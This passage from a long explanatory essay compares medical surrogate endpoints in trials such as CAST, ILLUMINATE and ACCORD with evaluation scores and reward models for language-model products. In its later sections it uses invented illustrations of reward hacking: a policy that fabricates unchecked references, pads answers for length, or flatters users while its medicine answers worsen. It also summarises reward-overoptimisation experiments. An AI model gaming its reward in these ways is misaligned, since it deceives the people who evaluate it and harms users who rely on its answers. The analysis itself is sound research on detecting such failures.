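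One reason for such a gap is that patients with less dangerous cancers tend to do well on both measures, whatever their treatment. An arguably more important reason, according to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, is that doctors act on the surrogate. If they give more aggressive treatment after surgery to patients without a complete response, a drug with a lower response rate may still lead to equally good survival. A company would weaken the link between score and outcome in the same way if its staff rewrote low-scored chatbot replies before sending them.

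The relationship between a proxy and an outcome can weaken after researchers have validated it, as it did for progression-free survival in colorectal cancer. The R² of 0.98 comes from a period when patients whose cancer progressed had only fluorouracil-based treatments. As more effective options became available, survival depended more on what happened after progression. The correlation also seems to depend on the type of drug. Aprile and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 in seven trials of cetuximab or panitumumab, which block a growth-factor receptor, but only 0.45 in eleven trials of bevacizumab, which acts on blood-vessel growth.

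Many surrogates in use have no trial-level support. Kemp and Prasad report that the FDA approved 55 cancer treatments based on surrogates between 2009 and 2014. For 36 of these, nobody had published a trial-level validation study, and only three relied on a surrogate that correlated highly with survival. They also cite a review of 65 surrogate-survival pairings, which rated the correlation high for 15, medium for 16 and low for 34. *FDA Acceptance of Surrogate End Points for Cancer Drug Approval* counts about 194 uses of surrogates between 1992 and 2019. About a third were the first use of that surrogate in that type of cancer, often with a weak or unknown link to survival.

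The pattern also appears outside cancer and outside the United States. *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024) looked for meta-analyses of the surrogates that the FDA lists for chronic diseases other than cancer. According to Emory University, 22 of the 37 surrogates had none. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined 37 surrogates in cancer appraisals by NICE, the agency that assesses treatments for England's health service. Evidence from randomised trials supported 11 of them, while 12 relied on clinical opinion and seven had no stated evidence.

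A missing study doesn't show that a surrogate is bad, but later trials of the approved drugs give some idea of the risk. Kemp and Prasad describe 36 cancer drugs that the FDA approved on the basis of surrogates between 2004 and 2008. After a median of 4.4 years, five had improved survival in a randomised trial, 18 had failed to do so, and the other 13 still had an unknown effect on survival.

Even the validation studies may be misleading. Only five of the 36 meta-analyses that Kemp and Prasad discuss attempted an exhaustive search, and those five obtained usable data from about half of the relevant trials. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* reviewed 91 studies and found that 54 per cent reported an R² between treatment effects and 21 per cent reported a surrogate threshold effect.

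### Treating product changes as trials

Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, applies the same approach to products built on language models. Each change to the product, such as a new prompt or a different model, counts as a trial. The surrogate effect is the change in an offline evaluation score. The true effect is what a large A/B test, a randomised experiment on live users, would measure. In his running example of a customer-support agent, the evaluation checks whether replies resolve tickets correctly, and the true outcome is whether problems stay resolved for a week without a human taking over.

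His proof that individual-level and trial-level validity are independent uses two constructions. In the first, every change raises the average score by 1 or 2 points and, whatever the gain, is equally likely to raise or lower true quality by 1 point. Within each change, an output's true quality is its score times a constant, plus noise. For a change that raises the score by 2 and lowers quality by 1, the constant is −½. Once we know an output's score, knowing whether the old or new version wrote it tells us nothing more about its quality, so Prentice's condition holds. But the constant differs between changes, so a developer who sees a gain of 2 points still faces a 50 per cent chance of harm.

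In the second construction, each change moves the score and the true outcome by the same amount, so the score gain predicts the outcome gain perfectly. However, the noise in an output's score is unrelated to the noise in its quality. The score therefore only roughly indicates which version wrote the output, so also knowing the version improves the prediction of quality. Prentice's condition fails even though the proxy is ideal for deciding what to ship.

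### Correcting for noise

A company's records contain estimates of effects, and noise in these estimates hides part of the relationship. The observed R² equals the true R² multiplied by the reliability of each measurement, meaning the share of the observed variance that comes from real differences between changes. In the support-agent example, real differences in score effects have a variance of 4 and noise adds 1, so the reliability is 0.8. Real differences in outcome effects have a variance of 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. With a true R² of 0.6, the records show

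0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

IQWiG's rules would class the true R² of 0.6 as unclear and the observed R² of 0.24 as low. The correction subtracts the known noise variances from the observed variances and leaves the covariance unchanged. Here it reduces the variances from 5 and 0.18 to 4 and 0.09, which brings the R² back to 0.6.

The correction can also make a proxy look too good. It assumes that errors in the two measurements are unrelated, which is doubtful if the company computes both from the same user sessions. When Schultzberg simulated errors with a correlation of 0.5, the average corrected R² was 0.98 instead of 0.6. The corrected R² can also be too high if the company ran A/B tests only on changes that had already scored well, because the remaining spread in scores can be smaller than the noise that the correction subtracts. In one example with a true R² of 0.6, the corrected figure was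 1.

### A rule for shipping without a test

With corrected estimates, Schultzberg calculates how large a score gain must be before a company can ship a change without an A/B test. Shipping is a mistake if the change has no benefit or does harm, and the rule keeps the probability of that at or below a chosen limit. He assumes that the true effects and the noise follow normal distributions. If x is the observed gain in score, the expected gain in the true outcome is then

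m(x) = μ_β + (C / A)·(x − μ_α)

and the variance around that expectation is

v = Var(β) − C² / A

Here μ_α and μ_β are the average effects of past changes on the score and the outcome, C is the covariance between the two effects, and A is the variance of observed score gains, including noise. In the example, all in percentage points, μ_α is 0.5, μ_β is 0.05, C is 0.465 and A is 5. The slope C/A is 0.093 and the standard deviation √v is 0.216. For a 10 per cent risk, the expected gain must be 1.28 standard deviations above zero, or 0.277 points. The score gain that gives this is

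x = 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) / 0.093 = 2.94

The company ships any change that gains at least 2.94 points, rejects any that loses more than 3.02, and runs an A/B test on the rest. Even with a true R² of 0.6, it would ship only 14 per cent of changes and reject 6 per cent without a test, leaving four out of five to be tested. The shipping threshold rises when the evaluation is less accurate, reaching 5.18 points if the standard error of the score gain doubles from 1 point to 2.

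These figures assume that the company knows the class's true averages and covariances, but in practice it must estimate them from past changes. In simulations with a 5 per cent limit, a rule based on 100 past changes broke the limit 20 per cent of the time, and a rule based on 400 broke it 6 per cent of the time.

Schultzberg also ran the procedure on real data from Upworthy, a website that randomly assigned readers to different headlines for the same article. He used 183 headline changes, each from a separate test. The proxy was a rating by the language model GPT-4o mini of how clearly a headline conveys what readers will get, and the true outcome was clicks. The corrected R² was 0.023. The fitted threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible gain is 100, so no change could ship without a test.

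The reliabilities were 0.93 and 0.74, too high for noise to explain the result. More likely, the judge rated clarity, while readers may click on headlines that withhold the point. The result shows that the rule screens out a poor proxy, but it is little evidence of how a judge designed to predict clicks would do. Each type of headline change also had too few examples (9 to 27) to rule out a relationship within that type.

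### What leaving the class costs

The 2.94-point threshold depends on the covariance C, which the company can only measure on past changes. Suppose that a stronger system finds more ways to raise the score without helping customers, and that this halves C from 0.465 to 0.232. Everything else in the example stays the same. At the old threshold, the expected gain in the true outcome becomes

m = 0.05 + (0.232 / 5) × (2.94 − 0.5) = 0.163

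and the standard deviation becomes

√v = √(0.09 − 0.232² / 5) = 0.281

Zero is now only 0.58 standard deviations (0.163 / 0.281) below the expected gain, so if the gain is normally distributed, it has a 28 per cent chance of being negative.

| | Validated class | Covariance halved |
|---|---|---|
| True trial-level R² | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Expected outcome gain at 2.94 points | 0.277 | 0.163 |
| Standard deviation | 0.216 | 0.281 |
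| Risk of no benefit or harm | 10% | 28% |

The risk nearly triples because the expected gain shrinks and the uncertainty around it grows. Most shipped changes lie above the threshold and carry less risk than one exactly on it, but their average risk also rises, from about 5 per cent to 22 per cent. The company would have to raise the threshold to about 7.2 points to bring the risk at the threshold back to 10 per cent, and only about one change in 700 would reach it.

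The scores would again give no warning, since their mean and spread are the same as before.

### Does a stronger model belong to the class?

The rule assumes that past changes and the next one are independent draws from the same population. This would make them exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and Schultzberg considers exchangeability the strongest assumption in his paper. Health agencies have similar requirements, and IQWiG's *General Methods* (2025) normally requires validation within comparable interventions, such as drugs with a comparable mode of action.

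A narrow class leaves little data, so it is tempting to pool different kinds of change. But pooling can create a relationship that exists in none of them. Suppose that minor edits to a prompt lower both the score and the true outcome by 3 points on average, and that model upgrades raise both by 3. Within each group, the two effects vary independently with a variance of 1, so R² is zero. In an equal mixture of the two groups, the difference between their averages adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance, giving

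R² = 9² / (10 × 10) = 0.81

The pooled data correctly show that upgrades do better than edits on both measures. They are useless for deciding which upgrade to ship.

Schultzberg simulated a less extreme case, with one class meant to resemble prompt edits (R² of 0.72) and another meant to resemble model swaps (R² of 0.02). The R² for the two classes pooled was 0.27. A rule fitted to the pooled data, with a 5 per cent limit, allowed about a tenth of the model swaps to ship without a test, and 10.6 per cent of those were mistakes. A rule fitted to model swaps alone would have required a test for every one.

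An accurate pooled R² doesn't prevent this. In another simulation, one change in five came from an unnoticed second group with a weaker link between score and outcome. The estimated R² was 0.34, close to the true 0.33, but 26 per cent of shipped changes were mistakes, although the limit was 10 per cent.

A more capable model is hard to fit into a validated class, partly because it isn't a random draw. A developer's next model will usually be more capable than all its earlier ones. To treat it as exchangeable with them, the developer has to assume that the relationship between score and outcome doesn't change with capability, which is what it wants to find out.

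A large upgrade may also lie outside the range of the data. In a record of 200 changes like those in the support-agent example, the largest observed gain would typically be about 6.6 points. For a new model that gains 8 points, the formula gives a risk of 0.03 per cent. That estimate relies entirely on extending a straight line past the last data point. Schultzberg notes that the line would bend if, for example, quality had a ceiling.

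Another difficulty is having enough comparable cases. A company may have hundreds of prompt edits on record but only a handful of new model generations. Buch and Schönstein found that five trials of 1,000 patients were usually too few, and a developer with five past generations is in a similar position. Testing more prompts per generation would make the estimate of each effect more precise but would not add another generation.

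Developers can check part of the assumption. Schultzberg suggests testing whether the slope between score effects and outcome effects is the same across candidate classes, and whether a fitted relationship predicts the results of changes left out of the fit. A developer could treat small and large upgrades as separate classes. But with few large upgrades, the test would often miss a real difference. Even a good average fit wouldn't show that the rule's error rates are right.

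Evidence that a proxy works for a broad class of changes has to come from varied changes, as it did for blood pressure. A developer has better reason to rely on a proxy for its next model if it has compared the proxy with the true outcome across new training methods, larger models and longer search than if it has made many more comparisons across prompt edits alone.

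## How a surrogate can improve while the outcome worsens

Some treatments have killed patients while improving the measurement that doctors used to judge them. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, define it as a case where the treatment improves the surrogate and patients with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes, but the treatment makes the outcome worse overall.

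The table lists three trials in which more patients died on the treatment that improved the surrogate, and a fourth, Concorde, in which the evidence of harm is weak.

| Trial | Patients | Surrogate, treatment against control | Deaths, treatment against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | 1,498 | Extra heartbeats cut by at least 80% on the drug, before randomisation | 63 of 755 against 26 of 743 |
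| ILLUMINATE | 15,067 | HDL cholesterol +34.2 against +0.5 mg/dl; LDL −21.5 against +0.9 | 93 of 7,533 against 59 of 7,534 |
| ACCORD | 10,251 | HbA1c of 6.4% against 7.5% | 257 against 203 |
| Concorde | 1,749 | CD4 count +20 against −10 cells at three months | 95 of 877 against 76 of 872 |

### CAST: suppressing extra heartbeats

After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) reports that several large studies had shown that patients with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, however well their hearts pumped. Suppressing the beats seemed sensible. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, did this, and their makers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking them when the trial's results came out.

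There was much less evidence from treatments. Beta blockers had reduced deaths after heart attacks, but the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, says it was unclear whether they did this by suppressing extra beats. Maloney thought they apparently did not. A pilot study of about 500 patients had tested whether the new drugs suppressed the beats, not whether suppressing them saved lives.

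CAST randomised only patients whose surrogate had already improved on a drug. Doctors first gave each patient a drug openly, and patients qualified if their extra beats fell by at least 80 per cent and their runs of rapid beats by at least 90 per cent. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) records that 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited by then had qualified and were assigned to either an active drug or a placebo.

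The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms early. According to the final count in NEJM Journal Watch, 8.3 per cent of patients on the drugs and 3.5 per cent of those on placebo had died after an average of ten months. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, caused 27 of the 37 excess deaths in the drug group. The investigators continued testing a third drug, moricizine, but later stopped that trial too because of excess deaths. Beta blockers were the only treatment known to save these patients' lives, and they belong to a different class from the three drugs that failed.

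### ILLUMINATE: raising "good" cholesterol

People with more HDL cholesterol have less heart disease, and people with more LDL cholesterol have more. Torcetrapib raises HDL and lowers LDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to LDL particles. *Cholesteryl Ester Transfer Protein Inhibition for Preventing Cardiovascular Events* (Armitage, Holmes and Preiss, 2019) traces the interest in CETP to the discovery in 1990 of Japanese people who lacked the protein and had very high HDL. Blocking it in rabbits also reduced the build-up of fat in their arteries. One early warning came in 2000 from a study of about 10,000 Danes by Agerholm-Larsen and colleagues, who found that two variants of the CETP gene were strongly associated with HDL but not with heart disease.

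All the patients in ILLUMINATE took the statin atorvastatin, which lowers LDL, and half also took torcetrapib. The trial was meant to run for four and a half years, but its safety board recommended stopping it after a median follow-up of 550 days. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that by then 6.2 per cent of the torcetrapib group had had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0 per cent of those taking atorvastatin alone, and that the death rate was 58 per cent higher in the torcetrapib group.

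Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by about 5 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The rise in blood pressure may not explain the deaths, because patients whose pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often than the rest (0.9 against 1.5 per cent). Deaths were more common among patients with larger changes in potassium and bicarbonate, which could fit an effect of aldosterone. These comparisons were made after the fact, and the cause remains uncertain.

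Statins had supplied much of the evidence that lowering LDL helps, and torcetrapib works by a different mechanism. No drug had provided comparable evidence that raising HDL helps. Three more CETP inhibitors have since gone through large trials, and none repeated torcetrapib's harm. Armitage and colleagues report that dalcetrapib raised HDL by about 25 per cent and evacetrapib by 132 per cent, but neither reduced cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib doubled HDL, also lowered the other kinds of cholesterol, and reduced major vascular events by 9 per cent over four years.

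### ACCORD: lowering blood sugar further

HbA1c is the share of haemoglobin with glucose attached, and it reflects a patient's average blood sugar over recent months. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (2008), the main ACCORD paper, notes that higher HbA1c is associated with more heart attacks and strokes in people with type 2 diabetes. The UKPDS, a randomised trial published in 1998, also supported using HbA1c as a surrogate. Strict blood sugar control in newly diagnosed patients reduced damage to small blood vessels, and the results suggested some protection for the heart, according to *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk*.

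ACCORD tried to lower blood sugar further, in sicker patients. It aimed for an HbA1c below 6.0 per cent in the intensive group and 7.0 to 7.9 per cent in the standard group. The main outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, was slightly less common in the intensive group (352 patients against 371), a difference that could easily be chance. But deaths from all causes were 22 per cent higher in that group (confidence interval 1 to 46 per cent), according to a summary from the Saudi drug regulator, the SFDA. *Does intensive therapy of type 2 diabetes help or harm?*, a commentary on the trial, says that the investigators stopped it early because of the deaths.

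The figures for four trials in *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* help to separate the possible explanations.

| | UKPDS | ADVANCE | ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time since diagnosis | Newly diagnosed | 8 years | 10 years |
| Median HbA1c at entry | 7.0% | 7.2% | 8.1% |
| HbA1c at the end, intensive against standard | 7.0% against 7.9% | 6.4% against 7.0% | 6.4% against 7.5% |
| Severe low blood sugar, intensive against standard | Varied by drug | 2.7% against 1.0% | 16.2% against 5.1% |
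| Deaths from any cause | Not given | 7% lower (not significant) | 22% higher |

The fourth trial, VADT, had 6.5 per cent more deaths with intensive treatment, also not significant. ADVANCE reached the same 6.4 per cent as ACCORD without extra deaths, so intensity alone may not explain the deaths in ACCORD, even though ACCORD went well below the level reached in the UKPDS. Patients in ADVANCE started closer to 6.4 per cent and had far fewer episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

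Low blood sugar accounted for few of the ACCORD deaths, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Diabetes trials as a whole also do not support HbA1c as a guide to survival. Baechle, Scherler and colleagues (2022), in *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?*, compared treatment effects on HbA1c with effects on mortality across 205 randomised trials and found a correlation close to zero. This evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests, because half of the comparisons lasted 26 weeks or less and there were only 361 deaths in total. HbA1c was nevertheless the main measure of efficacy in all 26 trials that led to FDA approval of diabetes treatments between 2003 and 2012.

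### Concorde: a milder failure

Among people with HIV, those with fewer CD4 cells are more likely to develop AIDS. The Concorde trial compared giving patients zidovudine immediately with giving them a placebo and letting them switch to the drug if their disease progressed. Patients treated immediately kept CD4 counts about 30 cells higher for at least nine months, but more of them died than in the placebo group. If the drug had no effect on survival, a difference in deaths at least that large would occur about one time in seven. Concorde is therefore better evidence that the surrogate, CD4 count, failed to predict a survival benefit than that the drug did harm.

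Other trials had similar results. May and Gillen summarise 16 trials of zidovudine and two related drugs that a US expert panel reviewed in 1993. Treatment improved CD4 counts in 13 of them, but among those 13 it had a favourable effect on the combined rate of AIDS and death in seven and on survival in only two. These failures occurred within a single family of HIV drugs, and the evidence for using CD4 count as a surrogate had come mainly from how the disease progressed without treatment.

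### Three routes to the paradox

In 2013 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele described three ways the paradox can arise: a harmful direct effect, confounding, and a lack of transitivity. He also turned them into questions to ask before relying on a surrogate. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) write in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that there is more reason to trust a surrogate if the answer to all three is "probably not". The answers depend on background knowledge of the disease and the treatment, and a worrying answer does not prove that the surrogate is bad.

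The reward-model examples below are illustrations with invented numbers, but Wang and colleagues' review of reward hacking includes real cases of padded and flattering answers.

#### A harmful direct effect

A treatment may help through the surrogate and harm by some other path. If it raises the surrogate by α, each unit of the surrogate is worth γ, and everything else the treatment does adds δ, then the total effect on the outcome is

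β = α·γ + δ

The surrogate shows only α. If δ is negative and larger than α·γ, the treatment does net harm.

Torcetrapib probably worked this way. Brody, Sitlani and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*, treat its harms as specific to the drug and probably not shared by other CETP inhibitors. They started with 200 blood proteins that changed in ILLUMINATE patients taking torcetrapib, set aside 70 whose changes could be due to altered cholesterol, and used genetic differences between people to estimate how changes in the rest affect health. Four had changed in a direction that should raise blood pressure, though two had changed in a direction that should lower it. A similar analysis of CETP alone reproduces none of the drug's harms, so studying the intended mechanism more closely would not have revealed them.

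CAST may be another case. Maloney points out that drugs for arrhythmia can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, though the trial could not establish that this was why patients died.

Suppose training raises a reward model's average score by 2 points, and each point reflects clearer explanations that increase the share of reliable answers by 3 percentage points, for a gain of 6. Suppose the same training also teaches the policy to invent references, which the reward model does not check, and that this makes another 10 per cent of answers unreliable. Reliability then falls by 4 percentage points overall, even though the reward model scored the explanations correctly.

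#### Confounding

The surrogate and the outcome may be correlated because something else affects both. In the two CAST trials, patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had a 41 per cent lower risk of arrhythmic death than those whose beats were hard to suppress. They also had less heart failure and fewer earlier heart attacks, but adjusting for such differences reduced the figure only to 34 per cent. Patients who responded to a drug were then randomised to that drug or a placebo, so easy suppression seems to have been partly a sign of a healthier heart. A doctor who watched only treated patients could have mistaken the lower risk for a benefit of the drug.

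HDL looks similar. Dalcetrapib and evacetrapib failed, and Armitage and colleagues note that variants of the CETP gene reduce heart disease only if they also lower apolipoprotein B100, a protein found on LDL particles. High HDL may mostly accompany good health rather than cause it.

If the surrogate has no effect of its own, confounding explains why a treatment is useless but not why it does harm. For harm, improving the surrogate must itself be bad for the outcome, with the confounder strong enough to hide this. Length can behave like that in written answers. Let K be how much the writer knows about a topic and L the length of the answer, and suppose that

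L = K + e

Q = 2K − 0.5L

where Q is quality and e is variation in length unrelated to knowledge. Knowledgeable writers have more to say, but for a given level of knowledge, every extra unit of length makes the answer worse. If K and e are independent and each has a variance of 1, the slope of quality on length in the existing answers is

−0.5 + 2 × (1/2) = +0.5

A reward model fitted to these answers would add half a point for each unit of length. But when a policy adds a unit of padding without any gain in knowledge, the true outcome falls by half a point. Collecting more answers of the same kind would make the +0.5 estimate more precise, but its sign would still be wrong.

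#### Lack of transitivity

A treatment may fail to improve the outcome on average even if it raises the surrogate on average and raising the surrogate improves the outcome on average. This is because the cases in which the treatment raises the surrogate may not be the ones in which raising it improves the outcome.

Suppose a proxy rises by 1 in 70 per cent of cases, where each unit is worth 0.1, and falls by 1 in the other 30 per cent, where each unit is worth 1.

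| Share of cases | Change in proxy | Worth of one unit | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +1 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 30% | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | +0.4 | 0.37 | −0.23 |

The treatment has no direct effect on the outcome here, and a higher proxy improves the outcome in every case. Multiplying the two averages gives a predicted gain of 0.4 × 0.37, or 0.148, but the actual change is −0.23. The difference, −0.378, is the covariance between how much the proxy changes and how much each unit of the proxy improves the outcome, which is negative because the proxy falls in the cases where each unit has the largest effect.

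A minority smaller than 30 per cent can have the same effect. The outcome worsens whenever the minority's share of cases, p, exceeds one in eleven, the point at which 0.1 × (1 − p) equals p, while the average proxy keeps improving until p reaches one half.

A chatbot's average score could rise while its overall benefit to users falls if most users ask casual questions and a minority ask about medicines. Suppose a new version flatters its users, which raises its score on casual questions and makes those conversations slightly more pleasant. Its answers about medicines become vaguer, score lower and are much less useful. Scoring each kind of question separately would reveal the drop, but someone would still have to decide how much a point is worth in each.

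None of the four trials clearly shows this route. Later analyses of ACCORD found that a starting HbA1c above 8.5 per cent and nerve damage predicted death. The treatment may therefore have suited some patients much less than others, but this doesn't show that their HbA1c rose.

The mix of cases can also change after validation. If 5 per cent of validation prompts are about medicines, the outcome improves by 0.045 and the new version passes even a direct test of quality. If hospitals then adopt the new version and the share rises to 30 per cent, it does harm. For this reason, Shafie Khorassani and colleagues let the risk of the paradox depend on patients' characteristics, so that researchers can estimate it for a population with a different mix of patients.

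### Conditions that rule the paradox out

Chen, Geng and Jia worked out in 2007 when a good effect on a surrogate can coexist with a bad effect on the outcome, and others have since looked for conditions that rule this out. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) review this work in *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*. A short derivation shows how such conditions work.

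Let m₀(s) be the average true outcome of the old policy's outputs that score s, and m₁(s) the same for the new policy. Write E₀ and E₁ for averages over the old and new policies' scores. The change in the true outcome then splits into two parts:

β = E₁[m₁(S) − m₀(S)] + (E₁[m₀(S)] − E₀[m₀(S)])

The first part compares the two policies' outputs at the same score. The second is the effect of the shift in scores, calculated with the old policy's rates. Three conditions together ensure that neither part is negative.

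| Condition | What a developer needs to test it |
|---|---|
| Rising scores: above every cut-off, the new policy has at least as large a share of its outputs as the old one | Scores from both policies |
| Monotonicity: among the old policy's outputs, a higher score never means lower average quality | Gold scores for the old policy |
| No hidden loss: at every score, the new policy's outputs are at least as good on average as the old policy's | Gold scores for both policies |

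The condition on rising scores requires more than a higher average. Suppose outputs scoring 0, 1 and 2 are good 20, 70 and 80 per cent of the time, respectively, under both an old policy and a new one. The old policy's outputs always score 1, while the new policy's outputs score 2 on 60 per cent of prompts and 0 on the rest. The average score rises from 1 to 1.2, but the share of good outputs falls from 70 to 56 per cent. This example meets all four of Prentice's criteria, illustrating MacCormick and colleagues' warning that the criteria do not exclude the paradox. A developer could catch the problem without new labels by looking at the whole distribution of scores instead of its average.

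The example with 70 and 30 per cent shows why this check isn't always enough. If every case starts at a score of 0, then 30 per cent of them fall to −1 and the condition on rising scores fails. But suppose the 70 per cent start at 0 and rise to 1, while the other 30 per cent start at 1 and fall to 0. The share of cases at the higher score then rises from 30 to 70 per cent, so the condition on rising scores is met. If each case's outcome is its score times the worth of a unit, cases scoring 1 were worth 1 on average before the change and are worth 0.1 after it. The average outcome drops from 0.3 to 0.07, the same loss of 0.23 as before, and only the condition of no hidden loss fails.

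Checking that there is no hidden loss, like running Prentice's regression, requires gold scores for the new policy's outputs, so this condition is the difficult one to check for a stronger policy. Without those scores, the developer can check the condition on rising scores but has to assume there is no hidden loss.

The published conditions differ in how much they require. According to MacCormick and colleagues, researchers can check those of Wu and colleagues with data from earlier trials and ordinary statistical software. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a surrogate that fails them may still be sound. In 2020 Yin and colleagues found testable conditions that are sufficient and almost necessary. Roughly, if the data fail them, some process that produces the paradox could have generated the same data. In 2026 Hsiao and colleagues added sufficient conditions that researchers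 can assess from data. As with Prentice's test, finding no violation in a small sample is only weak reassurance.

All of these conditions concern averages, and an average can improve while some people are badly hurt. In the version of the chatbot example where 5 per cent of prompts are about medicines, the average outcome improves but the chatbot answers every one of those prompts much worse. In 2021, Ma and colleagues derived bounds on the proportion of individuals for whom a good surrogate result can hide harm. Trials can give only bounds because no patient receives both treatments.

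Liu and colleagues deal with the missing information by planning for the worst case. They use the change in a patient's surrogate, multiplied by a weight b, to predict the change in that patient's outcome. Compared with ignoring the surrogate, this reduces the average squared error by

R = 2·b·c − b²·G

where c is the average product of the two changes and G is the average squared change in the surrogate. A trial cannot pin down c or G. Suppose for simplicity that G is 1 and that the data allow any c from 0.2 to 0.6. The weight with the best guaranteed result is then 0.2, which reduces the error by at least 0.04. If the data allow any c from −0.2 to 0.6, every weight other than zero could make the prediction worse, so the method ignores the surrogate. AI developers can narrow the range considerably by running both policies on the same prompts.

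### Estimating the risk

Nobody can guarantee in advance that the next treatment will meet the conditions, so Michael Elliott and colleagues proposed estimating how likely the paradox is. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues explain that the method starts from the two-level model of past trials and treats the effects on the surrogate and the outcome as draws from a joint normal distribution. It then calculates the probability that the next treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome.

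Schultzberg's support-agent example supplies all the necessary numbers, and they give:

| True effects of the next change | Covariance of 0.465 | Covariance halved |
|---|---|---|
| Score rises, outcome worsens | 12% | 20% |
| Score falls, outcome improves | 9% | 17% |
| Both move the same way | 79% | 63% |

With a trial-level R² of 0.6, about a fifth of the changes that raise the score would still make the outcome worse. If the covariance is halved, that share rises to a third. Both figures describe true effects rather than estimates, so a larger evaluation would not reduce them. Requiring a bigger gain in score would reduce them, and one of Elliott's measures is the size of the gain needed, calculated in the same way as the shipping threshold.

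The risk depends on how far the effects of changes tend to be from zero, as well as on R². If changes of this kind improved the outcome by 0.6 points on average, which is two standard deviations above zero, no more than 2.3 per cent of them could do harm, even if the score had no predictive value. But a surrogate with a very high R² can still predict the wrong sign quite often if most treatments have effects close to zero. A company whose recent changes have all been small should therefore expect more sign errors than its R² suggests.

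Once researchers have measured the surrogate in some patients in the new trial, they can also update the estimated effects and recalculate the risk, even if they have few or no outcomes. These calculations assume that the new trial comes from the same population of trials as the old ones, which torcetrapib and the CAST drugs give some reason to doubt.

### Resilience to a changed relationship

In 2025 Hsiao and colleagues studied the case where that assumption fails. Liu and colleagues describe their work as studying the paradox while allowing the relationship between surrogate and outcome in a new study to differ from that in earlier studies by a controlled amount. The analyst then asks how large the difference can be before the conclusion no longer holds.

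The policy whose share of high-scored outputs rose from 50 to 80 per cent remains an improvement as long as more than 57.5 per cent of its high-scored outputs are good. If the share had risen only to 55 per cent, the threshold would be about 74.5 per cent. Suppose the developer's uncertainty about the percentage of the new policy's high-scored outputs that are good follows a normal distribution centred on 80 per cent, the old policy's figure.

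| Standard deviation of the figure | Risk of harm if high scores rise to 80% | Risk of harm if high scores rise to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1% | 29% |
| 20 points | 13% | 39% |

A larger gain in score gives more protection only if the size of the gain is unrelated to how far the relationship between score and outcome has moved. With reward models the two may well be related, because a policy that exploits the score will tend to show an unusually large gain. Centring the distribution on 80 per cent would then be too optimistic for the largest gains, which look safest in the table.

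The standard deviation is also hard to choose. A developer can estimate it from how much the quality of high-scored outputs shifted with each past change. No such record exists for a policy much stronger than the earlier ones, so the break-even figure is probably the most useful result. If that figure is 57.5 per cent, experts can label a modest sample of the new policy's high-scored outputs and check whether their quality reaches it.

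## Measuring the proxy while a policy is optimised against it

Expert labels on the new policy's high-scored outputs show how well the proxy works for that one policy. But training produces a long series of policies, each selected more strongly for a high score than the last, and a proxy may work for the early ones and fail for the later ones. A test on a fixed set of outputs can't show when this happens, because the set stays the same while the policy moves towards whatever the proxy overrates. The toy judge with errors on rare bad answers passed such a test and then failed under optimisation. To find where a proxy stops working, developers have to optimise a policy against it and measure the gold score as they go.

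### The 2022 experiments

Each point on such a curve needs many labels, so using human raters is expensive. In 2022 Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and recorded the proxy and gold scores as optimisation progressed. They rescaled the gold scores so that the starting policy's average was zero and the standard deviation was 1.

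Both scores rose at first. Then the gold score levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gold score R well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises early on, and β sets how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain. Both numbers depend on the reward model and the method.

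The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning it is α − β·log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these distances back into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·exp(α/β − 1) |
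| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α/β | exp(α/β) |

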